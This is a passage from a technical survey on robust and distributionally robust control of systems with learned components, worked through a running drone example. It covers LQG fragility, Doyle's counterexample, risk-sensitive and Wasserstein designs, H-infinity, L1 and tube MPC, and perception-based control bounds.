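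The benefit depends on what the designer varies. Randomising only the variance of w would give a gain of 0.618 again, because that gain is optimal for every variance. Similarly, *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found that varying the camera position and table height improved the success of real robot arms more than varying the background, lighting or distracting objects, though varying all five worked best.

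The range of simulated slopes also matters. The drone with K = 1.11 still becomes unstable at a slope of 1.2, which its simulator never included. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes the general aim as training over a distribution broad enough to include the real world, but an unforeseen shift can fall outside that distribution.

*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a small modelling error leaves a system unstable. The system multiplies its state by 1.05 per step, but the designer estimates 1.01. With a heavy penalty on input, the LQG design for the estimate uses a gain of 0.0424, which leaves the true pole at 1.008. In the paper's simulations of a three-state system, randomising over the plausible parameters stabilised the system with fewer experiments than treating the estimate as exact.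 With plenty of data, the two methods improved at the same rate. Fujinami and colleagues do not prove the early advantage, and their theory assumes that the sampled range contains the true system with high probability.

### Doyle's counterexample

The failures so far involved errors that a designer might call large. In 1978, John Doyle showed that an LQG controller can fail under an arbitrarily small error. His system has two states, but its sensor measures only the first:

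dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + m u + w

y = x₁ + e

The factor m is the strength of the actuator, which the designer takes to be 1. The cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The noise w has intensity σ, and e has intensity 1. Solving the two Riccati equations gives the input u = −f(x̂₁ + x̂₂) and a filter that corrects both estimates by d(y − x̂₁), where

f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

The stability of the complete loop depends on the roots of a fourth-degree polynomial, whose constant term, 1 + (1 − m)df, must be positive. The loop is therefore unstable when m exceeds 1 + 1/(df). For q = σ = 1, f and d are both 4.24, so this limit is 1.056. An actuator 6 per cent stronger or 8 per cent weaker than modelled destabilises the loop.

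The loop also tolerates little delay. Its phase margin is about 9°, which means that about 9° of extra lag at the frequency where the loop gain is 1 would make it unstable. If the controller could measure both states and needed no filter, the phase margin would be about 62°, and the loop would stay stable with any actuator at least half as strong as modelled.

Assuming more process noise reduces the tolerable rise in m. Raising σ from 1 to 60 increases d to 10 and cuts this limit to 2.4 per cent. Raising q to 60 as well cuts it to 1 per cent. Even with q and σ close to zero, the limit never exceeds 6.25 per cent.

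The error in m acts on the system as an extra push of (m − 1)u. Like the drone's error of 0.7x, this push depends on the state through the controller. It affects only the second equation, whereas Doyle's assumed noise w enters both at once. Adding strong fictitious noise to the second equation alone restores much of the lost tolerance. With q = 1 and a noise intensity of one million there, the actuator can be anywhere from about half to six times its modelled strength, and the phase margin is 51°. Inflating the noise can therefore be an effective hedge if the noise enters where the error does. However, Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* that the altered filter performs less well on the original cost once the model is accurate.

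Learning the controller by trial and error does not avoid the problem if the cost function stays the same. Venkataraman and Seiler ran a policy search on a discrete-time version of Doyle's system with q = σ = 1,000. The optimal controller for this system becomes unstable if the actuator is 0.07 per cent stronger than expected. The best policy they found had a cost 8 per cent above the optimum and became unstable when the actuator was 1.1 per cent stronger. They propose adding random perturbations at the input during training, which improved the margins in this example. The size of the perturbations sets the balance between performance and robustness.

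Doyle's example is contrived, and Lee and colleagues say the same of their version. They add that similar sensitivity occurs in real systems that respond strongly to inputs in some directions and weakly in others.

### How much data fragile systems need

If a small modelling error can destabilise a loop, a designer who learns the model from data may need a very accurate estimate. Lee and colleagues calculate how much data this takes. For one unknown parameter and N recorded experiments, they prove that the expected excess cost over the optimal controller is at least

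H/(4 I N)

for some system close to the true one, once N is large enough. H measures how sharply the cost rises when the designer uses a wrong value of the parameter, and I is the information that one experiment gives about it. The bound holds for any method that turns a fixed data set into a linear controller, so a cleverer algorithm cannot beat it. A fragile system therefore needs a lot of data when H is large and the experiments do not give correspondingly more information.

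This happens in their discrete-time version of Doyle's system, where σ is both the sensor noise and the weight on the input. As σ shrinks, H grows as 2048/σ^1.5, while the information and the optimal cost level off. Reaching the same excess cost therefore takes 1,000 times as many experiments when σ is 100 times smaller. Less sensor noise and a smaller input weight make the system harder to learn because the optimal controller becomes more aggressive. H grows at the same rate in a variant that is stable without control.

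Some systems first respond to an input in the wrong direction, which makes them hard to control by any method. In one such system, halving a parameter that governs this behaviour multiplies the bound by 16 and doubles the ratio of the bound to the optimal cost. In another example, information is scarce, but strong random inputs during data collection increase it almost a thousandfold.

The bound assumes that the model has the right form, and a distribution shift can make that assumption false. Lee and colleagues consider a designer who fixes one entry of B at a value wrong by ε and learns another entry from data. The excess cost is then proportional to ε²H, and more data do not reduce it.

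Xu, Lee and colleagues (2021) had already found this pattern in learned controllers that use images. In *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?*, they simulated a cart that balances a one-metre pole. The controller estimated the position of one point on the pole, and the researchers hid the part above it. Control theory predicts that balancing becomes harder as this point moves down. With the study's parameters, every linear controller amplifies sensor noise at some frequency by a factor of at least 2.1 when the point is 0.9 metres up the pole, and at least 3.9 when it is 0.7 metres up.

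The table gives the share of 100 trials in which a policy trained by reinforcement learning kept the pole up for ten seconds.

| Height of the visible point | Exact position | Depth camera | Colour camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| 0.9 m | 100% | 99% | 1% |
| 0.8 m | 100% | 69% | 0% |
| 0.7 m | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The typical position error was only 0.03 per cent of the range with the depth camera and 0.25 per cent with the colour camera. Training also took longer with a lower point or a poorer camera. A second family of controllers, which combined a model fitted to data with H-infinity control (a worst-case design), got worse in the same way. Its best success rate was 76 per cent, with the exact position and the whole pole visible. These controllers usually balanced the pole from a small starting angle but failed almost at once from a larger one, where their linear model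 no longer fitted.

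## Hedging against a set of noise distributions

An LQG designer assumes one noise distribution. A more cautious designer considers a set of distributions around the nominal one, called an ambiguity set, and chooses the controller with the lowest worst-case expected cost over that set. The protection depends on which errors the set covers. In the running example, some sets make the controller react more strongly, while others leave its gain at 0.618 no matter how large they are.

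### The risk-sensitive cost

The oldest hedge of this kind does not mention a set. David Jacobson and Peter Whittle developed it in papers of 1973 and 1981. Let J be the cost of a whole run, P the nominal distribution of the noise over that run, and θ a positive number that expresses the designer's aversion to risk. The risk-sensitive cost is

(1/θ) log E_P[exp(θJ)].

The exponential gives high-cost runs extra weight. Suppose nine flights in ten have a cost of 1 and the tenth has a cost of 5. The average is 1.4, but with θ = 0.5 the risk-sensitive cost is 1.99. It approaches the average as θ goes to zero and the worst case, 5, as θ grows.

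A duality result connects this cost to a set of distributions:

(1/θ) log E_P[exp(θJ)] = max over Q of { E_Q[J] − KL(Q‖P)/θ }

KL(Q‖P) is the KL divergence, also called relative entropy, and Q can be any distribution of the noise. Petersen (2006), in *Minimax LQG Control*, gives a short proof. Let Q* be the distribution that multiplies the probability of each run by exp(θJ) and then rescales so that the total is one. Inserting Q* into the definition of the divergence gives, for every Q,

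E_Q[J] − KL(Q‖P)/θ = (1/θ) log E_P[exp(θJ)] − KL(Q‖Q*)/θ.

A divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical distributions, so the left side is largest when Q = Q*.

The right side of the duality describes a game. An imaginary opponent, usually called nature, chooses the noise distribution that maximizes the controller's expected cost minus a penalty of 1/θ for each unit of divergence from the design model. In the flight example, the opponent raises the probability of the high-cost flight from 10 to 45 per cent. This raises the expected cost to 2.80, and subtracting the penalty of 0.82 leaves 1.99. A larger θ lowers the penalty for a given divergence and so makes the controller more cautious.

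### The running example and its breakdown point

For the drone, let J be half the sum of x² + u² over the run (the half only simplifies the formulas), let w have variance σ² under the design model, and write s = θσ². The opponent can shift the mean of w by m and also widen its spread. A wider spread adds the same amount to the cost whatever u is, so only m affects the gain.

Suppose that a height error of x leads to a future cost of ½Px² plus a constant. The opponent then chooses m to maximise

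½P(x + u + m)² − m²/(2s).

If sP is below 1, the maximum is ½U(x + u)², with U = P/(1 − sP). The controller minimises x² + u² + U(x + u)², which gives u = −Kx with K = U/(1 + U), and P = 1 + K. Eliminating U leaves

P = ½ + √(¼ + 1/(1 − s)) and K = P − 1.

| s | Gain K | Mean of the worst error | Variance of the worst error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.618 | 0 | σ² |
| 0.25 | 0.758 | 0.19x | 1.8σ² |
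| 0.4 | 0.884 | 0.35x | 4.1σ² |
| close to 0.5 | close to 1 | close to 0.5x | grows without limit |

The worst error has a mean proportional to the height error, which independent noise cannot represent. With s = 0.25, the loop stays stable under the error of 0.7x that destabilised the LQG controller. If the design model is right, the hedged gains raise the cost by only 3 per cent for s = 0.25 and 12 per cent for s = 0.4.

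*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Cui, Başar and Jiang, 2022) gives the matrix version of these equations. The same controller also solves a deterministic game in which the opponent chooses the disturbance itself, subject to a penalty on its energy.

At s = 0.5 the product sP reaches 1, and the risk-sensitive cost becomes infinite for every controller because the opponent gains more from a larger departure than it loses to the added penalty. With the LQG gain, the cost already becomes infinite at s = 0.276.

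Unlike in LQG, the noise variance matters here even with an exact sensor, because s depends on it. If a designer sets θ so that s = 0.25 and then finds that the variance is twice as large, s becomes 0.5 and no controller has a finite cost. The designer then has to lower θ, which gives less protection per unit of noise.

### Is a risk-sensitive controller distributionally robust?

Taşkesen, Iancu and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control*, say that no fixed ambiguity set can reproduce the risk-sensitive cost for every J, because that cost lacks a property called coherence. Coherence requires, among other things, that doubling every cost doubles the risk. The worst expected cost over a fixed set does double, because the same distribution remains the worst. But at θ = 0.5, the risk-sensitive cost almost triples, from 1.99 to 5.70, when the two kinds of flight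 cost 2 and 10 instead of 1 and 5.

Petersen's results seem to point the other way. For a ball that contains every distribution within a divergence d of the nominal one, the worst expected cost is

min over θ > 0 of { (1/θ) log E_P[exp(θJ)] + d/θ }.

The designer can choose θ and the controller in either order. The best controller against the ball is therefore a risk-sensitive controller for a particular value of θ.

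The two claims are compatible because one concerns a penalty, where θ sets the opponent's penalty per unit of divergence, and the other concerns a constraint, where d limits its total divergence. Each radius d has a matching θ, but the match depends on the system and the cost. In the flight example, θ = 0.5 matches a radius of 0.41. If all costs double, the same radius matches θ = 0.25. A designer who fixes θ gets the controller for some ball, but has to calculate its radius to know which distributions the ball covers.

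For the drone, s = 0.25 corresponds to a divergence of 0.14 per step over a long run. The worst average cost within that ball is 3.45σ² per step for the hedged controller and 3.62σ² for LQG, so hedging lowers the worst-case cost by 0.17σ² but raises the cost under the nominal noise by 0.05σ². At s = 0.4, the divergence is 1.16 per step and the worst costs are 9.3σ² and 11.6σ², so hedging lowers the worst-case cost by about 2.3σ² and raises the nominal cost by 0.19σ². Hedging is therefore much more worthwhile against large departures from the nominal noise, provided that they are plausible.

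### Covering dynamics that the model leaves out

The distribution Q describes the noise over the whole run, so under Q the error at one step may depend on everything that happened before. Petersen, James and Dupuis used this in 2000 to cover unmodelled dynamics as well as unfamiliar noise. They let the opponent's budget grow with a signal z, a linear function of the state and input that the designer chooses:

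KL(Q‖P) ≤ E_Q[ ½ Σ z(k)² + d ]

This works because shifting the mean of Gaussian noise by m produces a divergence of m²/(2σ²). Suppose the drone's designer believes that the learned air model is wrong by at most 0.7|x|, on top of the usual noise. Setting z = 0.7x/σ makes the divergence limit just large enough for the opponent to introduce an error of that size at every height. The error can be a linear or nonlinear function of height, and it can change over time.

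The problem is still a risk-sensitive control problem, with a larger weight on x². For the drone with d close to zero, the best gain is 0.96. If the design model is right, the cost with this gain is 1.93σ² per step, which is 0.31σ² more than under LQG. If the error is 0.7x, the cost is 4.2σ² per step, whereas under LQG it grows without limit.

The guaranteed cost is 10.2σ², more than twice the 4.2σ², because the divergence budget covers many distributions besides those the designer had in mind, and some of them are worse. Petersen shows the same effect with a standard normal variable η whose cost, ½η², averages 0.5. Shifting the mean of η by up to 1 raises the average cost to at most 1. All these shifts lie within a divergence of ½, but the worst distribution within that divergence has an average cost of 1.573. It has zero mean and about three times the original variance, so in this problem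 widening the noise does more damage than biasing it.

The method also works with incomplete, noisy measurements. For each θ, the designer solves one equation for the filter and one for the feedback, checks that both have valid solutions, and then searches for the θ with the lowest guaranteed cost. Petersen applied the method to a simulated two-state system with one uncertain parameter. LQG was slightly better at the parameter's nominal value, but the hedged controller was much better over the whole range.

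### A separate set for each step

A single budget for the whole run lets the opponent use most of it in a few steps. *Distributionally Robust LQG Control under Distributed Uncertainty* (Falconi, Ferrante and Zorzi, 2023) gives the example of an aircraft in wind. Under a single constraint, the worst case may be an unrealistically strong gust at one instant and the nominal wind the rest of the time. A controller prepared for that gust performs worse in realistic weather. A single budget makes sense against a real adversary with limited means, but the paper argues that modelling errors usually occur throughout a run.

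The objection is weaker for the drone. Over a long run, the opponent gains as much from divergence at one step as at any other, so the worst distribution spreads its divergence evenly. The objection matters more when some moments are much more sensitive than others, such as the last seconds before a landing.

A separate limit for each step prevents this concentration. The set's other restrictions also affect the result. *Distributionally Robust LQG with Kullback-Leibler Ambiguity Sets* (Fochesato, Falconi and colleagues, 2025) requires the noise to have zero mean and be independent from step to step. It proves that a linear controller is then optimal and that the worst distribution is Gaussian, although the set contains many others.

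The proof bounds the true worst-case cost using two simpler problems. Restricting the designer to linear controllers and letting the opponent choose any distribution with a permitted covariance gives an upper bound. Restricting the opponent to Gaussian distributions instead gives a lower bound, and linear controllers are optimal there because the problem is ordinary LQG. Under a linear controller, a quadratic cost depends only on the covariances of zero-mean noise, so both problems lead to the same calculation with the same covariances. The two bounds are therefore equal, and the true worst-case cost equals both.

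This set provides no protection for the drone with its exact sensor, because the opponent can only widen the noise, which leaves the LQG gain unchanged. Taşkesen and colleagues therefore describe LQG with perfect observations as already robust. That is true for independent, zero-mean noise, but an error of 0.7x lies outside the set at any radius.

A noisy sensor does not necessarily change this. For a zero-mean normal distribution whose variance is v times the nominal one, the divergence is ½(v − 1 − log v), so a radius of 1 allows v = 4.5. If the drone's process noise and sensor noise have the same radius, the opponent multiplies both variances by 4.5. Their ratio is unchanged, so the filter stays the same. The hedge has an effect only if the designer trusts one of the two noise models more than the other.

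In systems with several states, equal radii can still change the controller, because the opponent can put more variance into the most harmful directions. Fochesato and colleagues tested a two-state system with a radius of 1 for every noise term, running 5,000 simulations with noise distributions drawn at random from the set. The average cost was 0.6287 with the hedge and 0.6587 with LQG, a reduction of 4.6 per cent. If the two controllers faced independent noise, this difference is only about twice its standard error, given the spread of the individual costs. Randomly drawn distributions are also a much milder test than the worst distribution in the set.

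Falconi and colleagues also limit the KL divergence at each step, but they let the distribution depend on the current state and input and have a non-zero mean. The solution is a risk-sensitive controller whose θ varies from step to step, so the gain does change. The two papers' controllers behave differently on the same drone because only Falconi and colleagues let the opponent bias the error or make it depend on the state.

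### Measuring departures by distance

The Wasserstein distance is an alternative to the KL divergence. It is a transport distance, like those that bound the loss of conformal coverage. Most control papers use the version that gives the smallest root-mean-square distance probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Shifting a distribution by b gives a distance of b, and the distance between two zero-mean normal distributions is the difference between their standard deviations.

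A Wasserstein radius has the same units as the error, whereas the KL divergence measures a departure relative to the nominal noise. Suppose a very accurate air model has errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, and a new wind adds a constant 0.3 to them. The Wasserstein distance is 0.3 per step. The KL divergence is 0.3²/(2 × 0.01²) = 450 per step, so any KL ball of ordinary size would exclude the new wind. A given KL radius therefore covers a smaller bias when the learned component was more accurate in training.

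Taşkesen and colleagues use a separate Wasserstein ball at each step, again with independent, zero-mean noise. Like Fochesato and colleagues, they find that the optimal controller is linear and the worst-case noise is Gaussian. The gain of the drone with an exact sensor therefore stays at 0.618.

With a noisy sensor, however, equal radii change the filter. Suppose the process noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the sensor noise has a standard deviation of 1, and both have a radius of 0.1. The worst standard deviations are then 0.2 and 1.1, so the variance of the process noise quadruples while that of the sensor noise rises by only 21 per cent. The filter's correction L rises from 0.095 to 0.166, so the filter relies less on the learned model. Hedging worsens performance by 0.018 per step if the noise does not shift, and improves it by 0.040 if both standard deviations reach their limits.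 Taşkesen and colleagues' experiments measure how fast their algorithm finds such a controller, but do not test how well the controller performs under shift.

*The Distributionally Robust Infinite-Horizon LQR* (Hajar, Kargin and colleagues, 2024) puts one ball around the distribution of the whole noise sequence, so errors at different steps may depend on one another. Over T steps the radius is r√T, so a constant bias of r fits inside the ball however long the run is.

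As the radius r goes to zero, the controller of Hajar and colleagues becomes the LQG controller. As r grows, it approaches the H-infinity controller, which minimises the largest ratio of output energy to disturbance energy. They support this with an argument about the limits and with simulations, but don't fully prove it. In a four-state aircraft model with r = 1.5, their controller's worst expected cost was 22.8 per cent lower than the LQG controller's and 19.2 per cent lower than the H-infinity controller's. The advantage over the LQG controller disappeared at very small r, and the advantage over the H-infinity controller disappeared at very large r.

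The drone example shows why a controller between LQG and H-infinity can be better than both. For noise of variance 1, the worst errors under the LQG gain (K = 0.618) include a slow, persistent part, because a constant error of b adds (1 + 1/K²)b² to the cost per step. That is 3.6b² for the LQG gain and 2b² for the H-infinity gain (K = 1). At radius r = 0.8, both gains have a worst-case cost of about 6.5 per step, while the risk-sensitive gain of 0.758 has a worst-case cost of 5.9. LQG has a lower worst-case cost than H-infinity below that radius and a higher one above it.

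No fixed gain, or any other controller with finitely many internal states, exactly reproduces the optimal controller for such a ball. Hajar and colleagues compute the optimal controller numerically and then approximate it. On the aircraft model with r = 1.5, a second-order approximation had the same worst cost as the exact controller, 153.2, but a first-order one had a worst cost of 5,789. A crude approximation can therefore raise the worst cost by far more than the hedge lowers it. They prove that the calculation converges only for scalar systems, and their method assumes that the controller can measure the full state.

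The sets compared so far have these effects on the drone when its sensor is exact:

| Ambiguity set | Permitted change in the error | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| KL ball over the whole run | Wider, biased or dependent on the past | Rises from 0.618 towards 1 |
| KL ball per step, Falconi and colleagues | Wider, biased or dependent on the state | Rises above 0.618 |
| KL ball per step, Fochesato and colleagues | Wider only | Stays at 0.618 |
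| Wasserstein ball per step, Taşkesen and colleagues | Wider only | Stays at 0.618 |
| Wasserstein ball over the whole run, Hajar and colleagues | Wider, biased or correlated over time | A dynamic controller between LQG and H-infinity |

### Designing for the worst share of runs

Some designers prefer to state their caution as a share of runs. The conditional value at risk, or CVaR, at level β is the average cost of the worst fraction β of runs. In the original flight example with β = 0.2, half of the worst fifth of flights cost 5 and the other half cost 1, so the CVaR is 3.

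CVaR is also a worst case over a set of distributions, those that raise no run's probability by more than a factor of 1/β. The logarithm of the probability ratio is therefore at most log(1/β), and so is its average, the KL divergence. Every distribution in the CVaR set thus lies in a KL ball of radius log(1/β), as Fochesato and colleagues point out.

The reverse does not hold, so the ball gives only an upper bound on CVaR. For β = 0.2 the radius is log 5 = 1.61. The worst distribution in that ball raises the probability of an expensive flight from 10 to 86 per cent and gives an expected cost of 4.46, compared with a CVaR of 3. A designer who uses the ball in place of CVaR will get a more cautious controller than intended.

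The ball has to cover the whole run because giving more weight to high-cost runs generally makes the errors at different steps depend on one another. Runs have a high cost when several errors push the same way. Fochesato and colleagues present the link to CVaR as an advantage of KL sets, but their controller uses sets that allow only independent, zero-mean noise, which excludes this dependence. For the drone with an exact sensor, their controller is the same for every radius and every β.

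### Choosing θ or the radius

The designer can set the radius by estimating how far the fitted distribution might be from the true one. If the designer estimates a mean and a variance from n independent errors, 2n times the divergence between the fitted and the true distribution approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, which stays below 6 in 95 per cent of cases. For n = 100 this gives a radius of 0.03 per step. Fochesato and colleagues suggest using the likelihood of the fitted model as a guide, because maximum-likelihood fitting is a search for the model with the smallest KL divergence from the true system.

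The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent instead choose θ by how well a statistical test could tell the nominal model from the worst one. If the data are equally likely to come from either model, and the models are close, the test picks the wrong one with a probability of about Φ(−√(D/2)), where D is the divergence over all the data and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. An error rate of 10 per cent corresponds to D = 3.3, so a designer who wants that rate picks the θ whose worst model has that divergence from the nominal one.

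With a log of 100 steps, D = 3.3 is 0.033 per step, almost the same radius as before. For the drone, this gives s = 0.15 and K = 0.694. With 1,000 steps, K falls to 0.645 because the longer log rules out more models. The worst model for s = 0.25 has a divergence of 14 over 100 steps, and the test would fail to distinguish it from the nominal model in only about one in a hundred trials.

Both methods, like conformal calibration, assume that the log comes from the conditions in which the drone will fly. A designer who expects distribution shift may therefore be right to use s = 0.25 even though the corresponding worst model is inconsistent with the log. Some simulations avoid this problem by using information that no designer has. In a building-heating test, for example, Fochesato and colleagues set the radius to 1.1 times the actual divergence between the nominal and the true noise.

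The designer can also start from a limit on the modelling error. According to Cui and colleagues, the risk-sensitive controller keeps the loop stable under any stable model mismatch whose gain is at most 1/γ, where 1/γ² corresponds to θ. For the drone, the root-mean-square modelling error can be up to √s times the root-mean-square size of x and u together. This factor is 0.5 at s = 0.25 and approaches 0.71 at breakdown. If the designer knows from physics that the air model will never be wrong by more than half the height error, they can set s = 0.25 without estimating how the noise distribution might change.

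## Designing for the worst error within a bound

A designer who knows only a bound on the error can choose the controller that performs best against the most harmful error within that bound. This approach uses no probabilities, unlike ambiguity sets, which treat the error as random.

The three main designs of this kind differ in how they bound the error. H-infinity control bounds its energy, the sum of its squares over the run. L1 control bounds its peak, the largest size at any step. Tube model predictive control takes a set of possible errors for each step and calculates a region around the planned path that the system cannot leave. Dean and colleagues say that H-infinity control is typically used for modelling error, and L1 control for real-time safety limits and saturating actuators.

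One kind of limit can be a poor substitute for another. If |w| never exceeds 0.5 in a flight of 100 steps, its energy is at most 25. But an energy of 25 also allows a single error of 5, so a designer who records only the energy limit has to prepare for an error ten times larger than any that can occur. Conformal calibration can also supply an energy limit if the designer scores each flight by its sum of squared errors.

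### H-infinity control and the cost of each gain

For the drone in the running example, the output is x and u together. H-infinity control minimises

γ² = max over w of Σ(x(k)² + u(k)²) / Σ w(k)²

for flights that start on target. A constant error has infinite energy over an endless run, so for such errors the ratio compares averages per step.

A linear loop responds to each frequency in the error separately. The lowest frequency is a constant error, and the highest is an error that alternates between +1 and −1 at every step. LQG assumes white noise, which contains all frequencies equally, so it minimises the average response over them, whereas H-infinity control minimises the largest response.

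Under a constant error of 1 and the input u = −Kx, the height x settles at 1/K, the solution of x = (1 − K)x + 1. The input has to cancel the error, so it is −1 for any gain K, and the cost per step is 1 + 1/K². Under the alternating error, the height swings between plus and minus 1/(2 − K), and the cost per step is (1 + K²)/(2 − K)².

| Gain K | White noise of variance 1 | Constant error of 1 | Alternating error of ±1 |
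|---|---|---|---|
| 0.618 (LQG) | 1.618 | 3.618 | 0.724 |
| 0.758 (risk-sensitive, s = 0.25) | 1.673 | 2.739 | 1.022 |
| 1 (H-infinity) | 2.000 | 2.000 | 2.000 |

For gains up to 1, the constant error is the worst of all errors with a mean square of 1, so its column also gives γ². Above 1, the alternating error is the worst, and at K = 1.1 the cost under it is already 2.73. The H-infinity gain is therefore 1. At this gain the drone corrects its whole height error at each step, so x(k+1) = w(k), and an error w adds exactly 2w² to the cost regardless of the other errors.

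Compared with LQG, the gain of 0.758 raises the cost per step by 0.055 under white noise and lowers it by 0.879 under the constant error. Increasing the gain to K = 1 adds another 0.327 under white noise and removes another 0.739 under the constant error. If each flight has either white noise or a constant error, the gain of 0.758 has a lower expected cost than LQG once the probability of a constant error exceeds 6 per cent. K = 1 improves on 0.758 only when that probability exceeds 31 per cent.

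Most flights will have both white noise and a constant error. With noise of variance 1 and a constant error b, the cost is the white-noise figure plus b² times the constant-error figure. Of the three gains, LQG has the lowest cost for b below 0.25, the risk-sensitive gain for b between 0.25 and 0.67, and the H-infinity gain for b above 0.67.

Both hedges worsen performance when the error alternates. The LQG gain leaves part of each height error for the next push to cancel, while the H-infinity gain uses control effort to remove it. Worst-case design is also wasteful if the designer knows the error's form. A controller that estimates a constant error and cancels it in advance has a long-run loss of only 1 per step, though it would typically do worse against errors that keep changing.

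The performance loss from an H-infinity hedge depends on the system. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) studies a mixture of random noise and an adversary with a limited budget. The best controller for this mixture is an H-infinity controller with γ above its minimum, at a value that depends on both the noise and the budget. Its performance loss under random noise alone has a lower bound proportional to η²/γ⁴, where η measures how far disturbances can push the state while the LQG controller is running. Doubling γ therefore divides this bound by 16. The loss is greatest in systems where disturbances can strongly excite some combination of states. In the experiments of *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (2023), such a controller could outperform LQG when the model error came from treating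 a nonlinear system as linear.

The drone's gain of 0.758 is one of these intermediate designs, with a guaranteed γ² of 4.

### The small-gain condition

An error that grows with the state, such as w = 0.7x, has no fixed energy or peak. Its limit is a ratio, and the designer has to check that the loop does not keep feeding the error. The small-gain theorem, which George Zames proved in 1966, gives a sufficient condition. Two stable systems connected in a loop remain stable if

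‖G‖ · ‖Δ‖ < 1.

Here ‖G‖ is the gain of the controlled system from w to x, and ‖Δ‖ is the gain of the model error from x back to w. A gain is the largest possible ratio of output size to input size, with both sizes measured by energy or both by peak. If the product of the two gains is below 1, any signal shrinks each time it goes around the loop.

For the drone with K between 0 and 1, ‖G‖ is 1/K by either measure, so an error of at most δ|x| satisfies the condition if δ < K. With δ = 0.7, the product δ‖G‖ is 1.13 for the LQG gain, 0.92 for the gain of 0.758 and 0.70 for the H-infinity gain.

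The same calculation shows how much margin is left. Suppose an outside disturbance of peak size d also acts on the drone. The largest height error X then satisfies X ≤ (d + δX)/K, which rearranges to

X ≤ d/(K − δ).

A disturbance of 0.1 can move the drone by up to 1.7 units at K = 0.758, but by only 0.33 units at K = 1. If white noise of variance 1 replaces the disturbance and the error is exactly 0.7x, the cost per step is 13.9 at K = 0.758 and 3.9 at K = 1. The gain of 0.758 passes the stability test but protects poorly against an error this steep.

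### Peak limits and tubes

L1 control minimises the largest deviation that errors of limited size can cause. If each error w has size at most W, the latest error moves the drone by up to W, the one before it contributes up to (1 − K)W, and so on. For K between 0 and 1, these contributions total at most W/K. With the conformal bound W = 0.5, the drone stays within 0.81 units of its target at the LQG gain, 0.66 at K = 0.758 and 0.5 at K = 1.

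No controller can guarantee a height error below 0.5, because it sets u before the error w occurs, and w can always push the drone further from its target. The L1 gain for the height error is therefore 1, the same as the H-infinity gain. In larger systems the two designs generally differ.

A designer can build several limits into one L1 problem. For a vehicle that has to follow a series of waypoints, Dean and colleagues divide each tracking error and each input by its permitted maximum. If the worst peak of these scaled quantities is below 1, the vehicle stays within every limit for all waypoint changes and sensor errors of the permitted size. Unlike an LQG controller, the resulting controller does not split into a filter and a feedback gain, so an engineer cannot design or test the two separately.

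Model predictive control plans the inputs for some number of steps, applies the first one, and plans again from the new state. The tube version plans a path z with inputs v for the system without errors and adds feedback towards that path:

u(k) = v(k) − K(x(k) − z(k)).

For the drone, the distance from the planned path then follows the same equation as the height error, with the factor 1 − K and the disturbance w. This distance never exceeds W/K, which is the half-width of the tube, so the planner keeps the path at least that far from every limit. If the ground is 2 units below the target and W = 0.5, the planned path can go 1.5 units below the target at K = 1 but only 1.19 units at the LQG gain.

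The planner must also reserve part of the input for corrections. At any gain between 0 and 1, the feedback may need an input of up to 0.5, so if the motors allow |u| ≤ 1, the plan can use only half their range. The drone gives up this space and power on every flight, even when the learned model is accurate.

The loss can be smaller over a short horizon. With the LQG gain, a drone that starts exactly on its path can be 0.5 units away after one step, 0.69 after two and 0.76 after three. The designer can also vary the set of errors along the path, using a narrow tube where the learned component is reliable and a wider one elsewhere.

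### When the bound holds only near the data

All these designs assume a known error limit, but a learned perception component may stay within that limit only near its training data. Dean and colleagues address this by proving a theorem about the component's accuracy and the loop's behaviour together.

Let R be the largest error at the training points and S the slope bound, which limits how fast the error grows with distance from them. Let D be the planned deviation, the largest distance from the training data if every measurement were correct. The sensitivity Φ is the largest deviation that measurement errors of size 1 can cause. Write ρ for the largest distance from the data during the run and E for the largest measurement error. Then

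E ≤ R + Sρ, because the error is small near the data, and

ρ ≤ D + ΦE, because a small error keeps the system near the data.

Inserting the first inequality into the second gives ρ ≤ D + ΦR + SΦρ. If SΦ is below 1, this rearranges to

ρ ≤ (D + ΦR)/(1 − SΦ) and E ≤ (SD + R)/(1 − SΦ).

The bounds can rely on each other without circularity because the state at any step depends only on earlier measurement errors. If the bounds have held up to one step, they hold for the next state and therefore for the next measurement.

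If S = 0.5, Φ = 1.2, R = 0.05 and D = 0.1, then SΦ = 0.6. The system stays within (0.1 + 0.06)/0.4 = 0.4 units of the data, and the error stays within (0.05 + 0.05)/0.4 = 0.25, five times the training error. The theorem also requires the slope bound to hold out to a radius r of at least 0.4.

The guarantee weakens quickly as SΦ approaches 1. If the slope were 0.8 instead of 0.5, SΦ would be 0.96 and the permitted deviation would rise from 0.4 to 4 units. Above a slope of 0.83 there is no guarantee. By contrast, the drone's height band widens only in proportion to its fixed limit W. A designer should therefore be more cautious about the estimate of S than about a fixed limit on w.

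Dean and colleagues print the bound on E with D where the proof gives SD. The same printed formula appears on their poster and in Sarah Dean's doctoral thesis, *Reliable Machine Learning in Feedback Systems* (2021). When S is below 1, this formula is valid but loose, giving 0.375 in this example instead of 0.25. When S is above 1, it is too low. With S = 2, Φ = 0.3 and the same R and D, it gives 0.375, but the proof supports only a bound of 0.625.

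To use the theorem, the designer adds a limit on Φ to the control problem. For waypoint tracking the condition is

(S + R/r) Φ + (Δ/r) Ψ + q/r ≤ 1,

where Δ is the largest jump between waypoints, Ψ is the largest tracking error that jumps of size 1 can cause, and q is the waypoints' largest distance from the training data. With the earlier numbers and r = 1, the first term uses 0.66 and leaves 0.34 for the other two. The designer can lower Φ by reacting less to measurements, but then the system follows its waypoints less closely. A better perception component or wider training data eases the trade-off.

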